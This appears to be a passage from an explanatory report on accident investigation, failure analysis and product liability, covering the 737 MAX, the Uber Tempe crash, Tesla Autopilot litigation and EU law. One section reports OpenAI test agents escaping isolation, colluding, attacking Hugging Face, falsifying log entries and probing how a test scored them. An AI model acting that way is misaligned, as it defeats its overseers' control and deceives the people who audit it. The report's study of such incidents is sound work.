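Unlike Uber, Boeing had carried out a formal safety assessment that included the failure that later led to two crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Both aircraft had an automated system called MCAS, which used fixed rules and no machine learning. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In each crash, the sensor in use wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

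Boeing's assessment rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, correct it and, if necessary, switch off the electric motor that moved it. According to a 2019 NTSB report, Boeing tested this assumption by having pilots in a simulator respond to the stabiliser moving as MCAS would have moved it. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the accident flights also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to make sense of several alarms at once.

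The low severity rating made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor. US rules do not allow designs in which one failure can cause a catastrophe, so a rating of "catastrophic" would have forced Boeing to change the design. The low rating depended on pilots limiting the effects of a failure, but Boeing left MCAS out of their manuals. Boeing also let MCAS move the stabiliser about four times as far in one activation as first planned.

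Boeing had evidence against the rating. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the usual assumption of about four, and had judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing's assumption about pilots had some basis. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew faced the same failure, turned off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. But their entry in the maintenance log left out important details, and the aircraft flew again the next day. The case supports the STPA rule that analysts should list an unsafe command even when a safeguard exists. If Boeing had first recorded what would happen when the pilots did not respond in time, its reliance on them would have been much easier to question.

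The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, had delegated much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. Delegation can be reasonable, since a manufacturer's engineers often know a design best, but the regulator has to know enough to recognise which parts it should check itself. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate.

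In 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, because two of its pilots had misled officials about MCAS. Boeing avoided a trial by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022. The department later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, but it then made a new one with the company, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

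Boeing therefore paid heavily, but the criminal case was about deceiving a regulator, not the severity rating or the single sensor. In Tempe, only the person nearest the machine was convicted. The 737 MAX pilots were dead, and the records prosecutors used included messages between Boeing employees.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to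 keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI ran the tests in isolation, so it had allowed for an agent acting outside them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had disabled certain safeguards to measure what the models could really do, and that the guardrails on its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. It also describes two warnings: agents had communicated in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. An internal team noticed some of the communication in late May, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

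The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The article, published before the outside investigation, describes the agents' goal as stealing test answers. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them, partly because many had tasks with no legitimate solution. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed that motive.

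OpenAI was both designer and operator, and it also set many of the terms of the outside investigation. Those terms were very different from the NTSB's in Tempe:

| | Tempe | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the investigation | US law | An agreement with OpenAI |
| Time | 20 months from crash to report | Six days on the premises, four weeks from agreement to report |
| Subject | The car, driver, company and regulators | The agents' conduct over 18 days |
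| Company's safeguards and planned fixes | Included | Excluded |
| Control over publication | The NTSB's | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

OpenAI chose the 18 days, which excluded the earlier communication in May and the later part of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. The parties agreed on seven questions. OpenAI asked for one of them, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but this was outside the scope. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used.

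The investigators, who took no payment, had considerable help within these limits. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had planned for two days on the premises but invited them back twice, which changed the results. The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later supplied nearly 1,200, with some overlap, from a search for agents that had used the main message board, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

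The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. Most transcripts had small gaps, and about 7% contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsified entries found were obvious, small-scale tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not run the main model themselves, so they could not check an explanation by trying to reproduce the behaviour.

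The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several of its errors late, found that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their broad findings, such as the number of agents involved, are probably more reliable than their accounts of particular agents' motives.

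Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent, while Jackson and Ford call its limits "terrifying". Both reactions are understandable, because few companies have given outsiders this much access to an embarrassing failure, but OpenAI still decided which parts those outsiders could examine.

On 28 July, the day before it agreed to these terms, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. Investigators could run the models, interview staff and search the training data. They would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries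 to establish basic facts sooner. It had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

METR's root-cause questions are mostly about models and training. To assign responsibility, investigators would also have to ask who approved the test with safeguards disabled, and what the team that noticed the activity in May did next.

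No court has yet ruled on liability for the attack. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop such tests until it can show they are safe. The states believe OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. California sued the company in November 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

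### Why safety investigators avoid blame

The NTSB states that it "does not assign fault or blame", and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The main reason is that someone who expects a lawsuit or dismissal will say as little as possible, so investigators learn less about how to prevent the next accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of accidents and near misses and look for patterns in them. Near misses are especially easy to hide, because nobody has been hurt and often only one person knows.

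Uber encouraged its drivers to report their own violations, but it could dismiss them for using a phone while driving. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it found that 18 drivers had broken the phone policy, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Drivers who struggled to pay attention had good reason to keep quiet, so Uber had little chance of learning how common the problem was.

Ryan and colleagues favour a "just culture", in which an organisation encourages people to report incidents without fear of blame. Most versions still allow punishment for recklessness, but it is hard to decide where recklessness begins. Research on automation gives managers reason to expect that a driver's attention will drift, but streaming a television show is a choice. Vasquez's conduct included both, so even a company with a good safety culture might have dismissed her, though it would also have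 asked how many other drivers were doing the same.

### Hindsight and the choice of where to stop

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning of it, and it can make an ordinary decision look careless. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the events in Tempe were "predictable except for the exact time and place". One way to test that claim is to consider only what Uber knew before the crash.

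Some of that evidence was reassuring. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car, and only two involved the test car hitting something. But drivers regularly came across pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber knew that some drivers used phones and that its software made mistakes. Landsberg's claim therefore holds for the general kind of accident, but not for the particular sequence of labels that led to Herzberg's death.

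Hindsight also makes repairs look easier than they seemed at the time. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radar, which let Volvo's emergency braking stay on. That change alone doesn't show that the engineers had ignored an obvious solution, so it is fairer to ask whether anyone looked for a fix or added another safeguard in the meantime.

The "root cause" an investigator finds also depends on where they stop looking. The car hit Herzberg because Vasquez was not watching. Vasquez could keep looking away because Uber seldom checked its videos and had removed her colleague. Uber could run its tests that way because Arizona did not ask for a safety plan. Each explanation is true, and each points to a different party. A prosecutor may stop at the first person who broke the law, while an engineer may continue until they find something a company can change.

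The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but none of its six recommendations was about punishing or replacing drivers. Two went to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. Someone who read only the probable cause would get a very different impression of who needed to act.

Investigators of the second 737 MAX crash openly disagreed about how far to look beyond MCAS. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, concentrated on MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the report included too little about the crew's actions. Ethiopia's government owns the airline and Boeing is an American company, so outsiders might suspect either side of favoring its own country. But the French accident investigation agency also thought the crew's performance needed more attention,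 which gives the objection more weight. Studying how the pilots reacted to several alarms can help show what was wrong with the aircraft's warnings, so the objection does not imply that the pilots deserve blame.

### Justice needs causes too

Even if an investigation avoids assigning blame, courts and newspapers can still blame the person at the controls, especially if nobody establishes what managers and regulators contributed. Most legal and moral responsibility depends on causation, so a family that wants to hold a company to account needs the same facts as an engineer who wants to prevent another death. Careful findings can also protect people. Ryan and colleagues point out that records of who did which task can show that an engineer acted diligently.

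The Yavapai prosecutor cleared Uber over the Tempe crash eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's safety culture. The office gave no reasons, so nobody outside it can tell whether those findings would have changed its decision. When prosecutors charged Vasquez, the NTSB report had been public for ten months and had named her inattention as the probable cause.

A common compromise is to keep the two processes separate, so that investigators protect what people tell them in confidence while courts gather their own evidence. This helps people speak openly, but it may not treat everyone equally. Most of the evidence against Vasquez was recorded automatically. A camera filmed her eyes, and police obtained the streaming records from the companies that held them. Evidence about why Uber removed the second employee depends much more on the company's own documents and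 what its managers are willing to say. The evidence in the OpenAI investigation was similarly uneven, with millions of words of the agents' reasoning but very little about the decisions of the people who ran the test.

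## Failure analyses in negligence and product liability cases

People harmed by a machine can sue its maker even if prosecutors have cleared the company, as they cleared Uber. They usually have to show only that their account is more likely true than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. In a negligence claim they argue that the defendant was careless, and in a product liability claim that the product was defective. Either side may rely on a failure analysis, including one the other side wrote.

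### Careless conduct

To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the duty's scope. American judges sometimes explain breach with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. It is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

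where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss the accident would cause.

A fault tree can help estimate P. Suppose the invented hospital receives 5,000 urgent letters a year. In its fault tree, adding a second reviewer who works independently of the first cuts the expected number of missed patients from 17.5 a year to 8.5. If one in 20 missed patients suffers lasting harm, and a court would value that harm at $400,000, the second reviewer prevents 9 × 0.05 × $400,000 = $180,000 of harm a year. A hospital that refused to spend $90,000 on that reviewer would look careless. Juries seldom do this calculation, but they weigh the same factors informally.

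The harm must also be foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the particular victim.

A claim can fail on causation even when the carelessness is plain. Suppose hurried reviewers in the invented hospital miss 50 of every 100 wrong marks, while reviewers with enough time miss 10. Enough time would have prevented about 40 of the 50 misses, so the probability that lack of time caused any one of them is 80%. If hurried reviewers missed only 15, the probability would be 5 in 15, or a third, and the claim would probably fail. In both cases the patient would usually also have to prove that the delay made the illness worse.

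### Defective designs

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. Chizek, in *How Safe is Safe Enough*, a comparison of legal and engineering standards, explains that US courts nevertheless require a product to be only reasonably safe. They use two main tests for a defective design:

- Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use.
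- Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, and considers how well a safer alternative would work and what it would cost.

According to Chizek, most US jurisdictions use some form of the risk-utility test, and most require evidence that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. Florida lets claimants use either this test or the consumer-expectations test, as the defence law firm WSHB notes in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

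The expectations test works poorly for the model in the invented hospital, because patients don't know how many letters such a model ought to get wrong. The test would work better if the software company had advertised that the model never misses a cancer. Under the risk-utility test, the patient's lawyer could propose a version trained on more letters about rare cancers and show that it would have marked this patient's letter urgent.

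The law treats manufacturing defects separately. These are departures from the intended design, such as a badly welded joint in one car. Every copy of a trained model normally has the same weights, so claimants suing over its errors will usually have to challenge its design or the warnings that came with it.

### What a worksheet can prove

Before a US trial, each side can request the other's documents. Chizek lists what a claimant's lawyer will typically ask a manufacturer for, including design records, changes to specifications and documents showing who was responsible for decisions. An FMEA worksheet contains much of this in one place. Here is how the invented software company's worksheet might enter a trial:

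| Point in dispute | Entry that supports it | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| The harm was foreseeable | "Model marks urgent letter routine", with a severity of 9 | The team listed hundreds of failures and had good reason to think this one rare |
| A safer design was available | Recommended action: add letters about rare cancers | Too few such letters existed, or adding them would have caused other errors |
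| The company took due care | Closed action with test results | The test left out the kind of letter that the model got wrong |

Complying with safety standards helps a defendant but seldom rules out liability. Chizek explains that breaking a mandatory safety standard amounts to negligence in most US jurisdictions, while for most products a company that met every standard may still have to explain why it did not do more. The same is true of following industry custom. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Hand's court held that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a useful device.

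The dispute over Toyota's electronic throttles shows that an FMEA can help a claimant identify a possible failure without proving that it caused the harm. Drivers had complained for years of sudden acceleration, and in 2010 the US road safety agency asked NASA to examine the 2005 Camry. NASA's engineers used an FMEA to look for failures that could open the throttle wide without triggering the car's safeguards. They found two that were theoretically possible: a software failure in the main processor that the monitoring processor did not detect, and a pair of sensor faults that together looked like a driver pressing the pedal. They then analysed the software and tested cars from reported incidents, but found no evidence that either failure had caused the acceleration. They acknowledged that no practical amount of testing could guarantee fault-free software.

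*Bookout v. Toyota*, which an Oklahoma jury decided in 2013, concerned a 2005 Camry that left a highway, ran through an intersection and hit an embankment, injuring the driver and killing her passenger. The claimants' software expert, Michael Barr, testified that his team had found a malfunction in the main processor that could open the throttle without the driver's input, the kind of malfunction NASA had looked for. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

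NASA's FMEA identified the failure the claimants needed to find, but it did not prove that the failure had happened in this car. It also could not prove what Toyota knew when it designed the throttle, because NASA did the analysis years later. Barr described a mechanism in his testimony, but the jury still had to infer from the circumstances of the crash that the software was to blame. Toyota could cite NASA's conclusion in response. A worksheet written by Toyota's own engineers before 2005 would have been much stronger evidence on foreseeability, whichever side it favoured.

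### A third of the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the fault between Tesla and a driver, George McGee. In April 2019 McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee pressed the accelerator, which overrode a limit of 45 miles per hour, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

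The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that helped each side:

| Helpful to Tesla | Helpful to the claimants |
|---|---|
| McGee admitted that he had not been looking, and that he would otherwise have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet | The car detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but gave no warning of them and did not brake |
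| The manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with an attentive driver | Tesla let drivers turn on Autopilot on two-lane county roads |
| The claimants' experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot | Tesla's system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, and Tesla had not significantly restricted his use of it |

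After a strikeout, McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. An FMEA would list the strikeout as a safeguard. Records of McGee bypassing it helped show that his misuse was foreseeable.

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim because the claimants had no evidence that the car departed from Tesla's design, but the design-defect claim went to the jury. The claimants argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and used a better system for keeping drivers attentive. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers from the verdict that the jury agreed with both arguments.

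In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the claimants, and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the about $129 million in compensation was more than $42 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

These percentages compare how badly the parties behaved. They do not measure how much each caused, because if the crash needed both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's formula. What the percentages mean in money depends on who is hurt and where. Suppose a jury divided the fault for a $1 million injury in the same way:

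| Injured person | Local rule | Manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Each party pays only its own share | $330,000 |
| Bystander | The claimant can collect the full sum from any party at fault | $1,000,000 |
| Driver | The driver's own fault reduces the award | $330,000 |
| Driver | A driver who is mostly at fault gets nothing | $0 |

According to Marquette Law School, most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. A carmaker could therefore pay only when the car hits someone else, even if the same defect was present in every crash.

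In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and its latest update is the Chamber's own brief of 9 July. The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The tugboat case partly answers this, since an industry's standard may itself be careless. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more narrowly that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

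Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the verdict against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. If the court counts the full amount, the limit would be about $387 million, which is more than the jury awarded and so would not help Tesla.

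### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also depends heavily on what a company could foresee, but it is neither a negligence claim nor a product liability claim. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. As Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports, Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers the public. The state alleges that OpenAI:

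- tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and too little oversight;
- ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out of their test environment;
- misled the public about its safeguards;
- lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, by its own account to the attorney general's office;
- obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

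The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The warning signs OpenAI had in May and early July give this claim some support, as does its decision to isolate the tests. But the isolation was also a precaution, so the court may have to decide whether it was adequate after the warnings. The most useful evidence would be a record of what OpenAI's staff concluded from those warnings.

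OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also notes that OpenAI points to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was normal for the industry, but it weakens any argument that nobody could have foreseen the attack, because a problem that every lab has identified is foreseeable.

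Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from those practices, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. They could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to a customer. For a company of OpenAI's size, the ordered changes may matter more than the penalties.

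A nonprofit had already sued over the same attack. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the nonprofit's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The claims in both suits are still unproven, and neither suit would determine what OpenAI owes a person who suffers a physical injury.

### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

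Software, including AI systems and online software services, now counts as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

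Suppose the invented hospital is in the EU and a patient's cancer advances after a wrong mark. The patient could claim against the software company as manufacturer, and against the developer of the underlying model if the defect was in that component. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too, and in some circumstances so are warehouses, distributors and online platforms. The hospital is ordinarily a user, so the patient would have to sue it under other national law. But anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service can count as its manufacturer, so a hospital that retrains the model risks being treated as one.

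If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full sum from any of them. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce that sum, so a clinician's carelessness would not lower the award against the software company, though the company might recover money from the hospital afterwards. In a case like *Benavides*, the bystanders could recover full compensation from the manufacturer.

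The directive's rules on evidence may matter most for AI. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Courts must also presume some facts, unless the defendant rebuts them:

| Situation | What the court presumes | Instance from the invented hospital |
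|---|---|---|
| The defendant does not disclose relevant evidence when ordered | Defect | The company refuses to hand over its FMEA |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The company skipped a required test |
| The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use | Defect | The software marks every letter routine for a day |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | The model misses cancers, and the patient's cancer advances |
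| Proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain why the model marked this letter routine |

The last presumption could help patients most in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact, and may change little where "more likely than not" is already enough. According to the directive's recitals, a claimant can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the AI system works.

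Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit it. A company cannot use the defence just because its own engineers missed the problem. A worksheet row that lists the failure would make the defence very hard to use.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover property used only for work or data used for work. Hugging Face could not have claimed because it is a company, and neither could someone whose only loss was a job that a biased system denied them.

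Member states must pass national laws to carry out the directive by 9 December 2026. If a government is late, a patient generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state. Patients' protection could therefore differ between countries at first, even though the rules are meant to be the same.

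### When care is not enough

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk AI agents pose. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes no compensation to the people it harms.

Suppose the software company behind the hypothetical hospital's model earns $2 million a year before safety costs and damages. Without safeguards, the model would cause $5 million of harm a year. Safeguards costing $500,000 a year would cut this to $3 million, and nothing could cut it further. Under negligence, the company buys the safeguards, owes nothing for the remaining harm, and makes $1.5 million a year. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the remaining $3 million of harm. It would then lose $1.5 million a year even with the safeguards, so it withdraws the model.

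Withdrawal is the right result if the model has few other benefits. But suppose it also gets other patients treated sooner, a benefit worth $4 million for which the company cannot charge. Withdrawing it would then cost society $2.5 million a year. Strict liability therefore makes companies take account of harms that care cannot prevent, but it may drive products off the market when their benefits go mainly to other people. Under strict liability, claimants also do not have to prove what a careful AI company would have done, which is difficult when the industry has few settled practices.

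US law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, that are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully. Testing agents' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off arguably fits that description, but using a model to sort letters does not. Courts have mostly applied this rule to physical harm, so they would have to extend it to cover a stolen password or a leaked database.

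Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by US senators in autumn 2026 for a statute that would make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Holding users liable is harder to justify when, like the invented hospital, they cannot inspect the model. Criminal liability suits a company that hides a known danger better than one that did all it could, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. No form of liability deters much if the damage would exceed everything the company owns, unless the law also requires it to carry insurance.

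### Does honesty create evidence?

A company that writes down how its product could hurt people creates evidence that anyone the product hurts could use in a lawsuit against the company. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," and they expect company lawyers to push for less candor.

There is reason to take this seriously. In experiments that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more if it had weighed the cost of a repair against the lives it would save. A company could conclude that it is safer not to do the calculation. But the effect of an analysis depends on what the company did next. The invented software company might be in any of these positions when a patient sues:

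| What the company did about the failure | Likely effect in a negligence case |
|---|---|
| Listed it and made an effective change | Strong evidence of care |
| Listed it and rejected a change, with reasons | Depends on whether the reasons were good |
| Listed it and did nothing | Strong evidence of carelessness, and perhaps grounds for punitive damages |
| Never looked for it | Careless if a reasonable company would have looked |

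The objection is strongest for a company that expects to find problems it will not fix. Such a company is better off in court if it never looks, unless the claimant can show that it should have. A company that intends to act on what it finds has much less to fear. VandeHei and Allen themselves note that AI companies will argue that they often warned of dangers and worked to reduce them. Chizek adds that a company conclusively shows due care if it proves that nobody could feasibly have made the product safer at the time. An honestly completed worksheet is one of the few ways to gather that proof.

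Legislators have also protected some candid analyses of failures. Under a 2005 US law, claimants generally cannot obtain the analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to patient safety organisations. The protection does not cover the patient's medical records, so claimants can still obtain the facts. AI developers have no general equivalent of this protection. They can ask lawyers to run an internal investigation and claim legal privilege over it, but this may keep the findings from the engineers who need them.

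In US federal courts, a claimant cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The claimant can still use it to rebut a company's claim that the repair was not feasible. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its radar so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In a civil trial, this kind of rule would have applied to that change. California's courts, however, allow such evidence in strict product liability cases. Many courts do not extend the federal rule to the investigation that led to a repair.

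Courts can also penalize a party for hiding an analysis. The European presumption of a defect does this directly, and US judges can tell a jury to assume that electronic records were unfavorable to a party that destroyed them to keep them out of a case. Suggestions at the *Benavides* trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash may have contributed to the punitive award, according to Marquette Law School.

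A company that never wrote anything down avoids all of these penalties. Strict liability partly removes this incentive to stay ignorant, because the claimant does not have to prove what the company knew. The company owes the same compensation whether or not it knew of the danger, and an analysis might prevent the accident. Punitive damages, where they exist, would still depend on what the company knew, so a company that found a danger and ignored it would remain worse off than one that never looked.

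## Legal duties to analyse, document and report failures

Lawsuits come after a harm, and in some of them a company is better off if it never looked for failures. Regulators can remove that advantage by requiring companies to analyse possible failures in advance, document the analysis and report what goes wrong. The European Union has gone furthest in imposing these duties for AI, although most of its rules for products like the invented hospital's do not apply yet.

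### Duties under the EU AI Act

The most detailed rules in the EU AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and many medical devices that contain AI. In the Act, "provider" roughly means the designer of a system and "deployer" its operator. The European Commission publishes the current text online, article by article.

Under *Article 9*, providers of high-risk systems must manage risk for as long as the system exists. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must also revise the estimates with data from actual use and take measures to address the risks. Design changes come first, then controls, then information and training for deployers, the order ISO/IEC recommend for safeguards generally. Providers must also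 test the system before release against metrics and probability thresholds they chose beforehand.

The step on taking measures refers back only to risks from intended use, which leaves it unclear whether the measures must also cover misuse. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, indicates that they should cover foreseeable misuse, and that providers should justify and document significant decisions.

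A company could do much of this with an FMEA or an STPA, but Article 9 does not name a method. The remaining risk from "each hazard" must be acceptable, and so must the total remaining risk. The Act does not set an acceptable level and leaves the first judgment to the provider. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching the strictness of safeguards to how severe and uncertain a risk is.

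Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. In the hypothetical hospital, the software company can tell the managers that a proper review takes two minutes a letter, but it can't hire reviewers. Staffing falls under Article 26, which covers deployers. The hospital would have to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it had reason to think the tool was dangerous even when used as instructed, it would have to tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

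For a clinician who has 36 seconds for each letter, the important question is whether "support" in Article 26 includes time. A lawyer could reasonably argue that it does, but the article does not mention time, and it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The duty still belongs to the hospital, so the managers could not fulfil it by telling the clinician to be careful.

### When an operator becomes a designer

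A hospital becomes a provider under *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but must help the new provider.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specified in July 2026 what this help includes. The original provider must give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes". A provider that withholds these can be fined.

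This rule requires one company to share its knowledge of failures with another, but it has two gaps. A company that has never looked for failure modes knows of none to share. The duty also does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do that.

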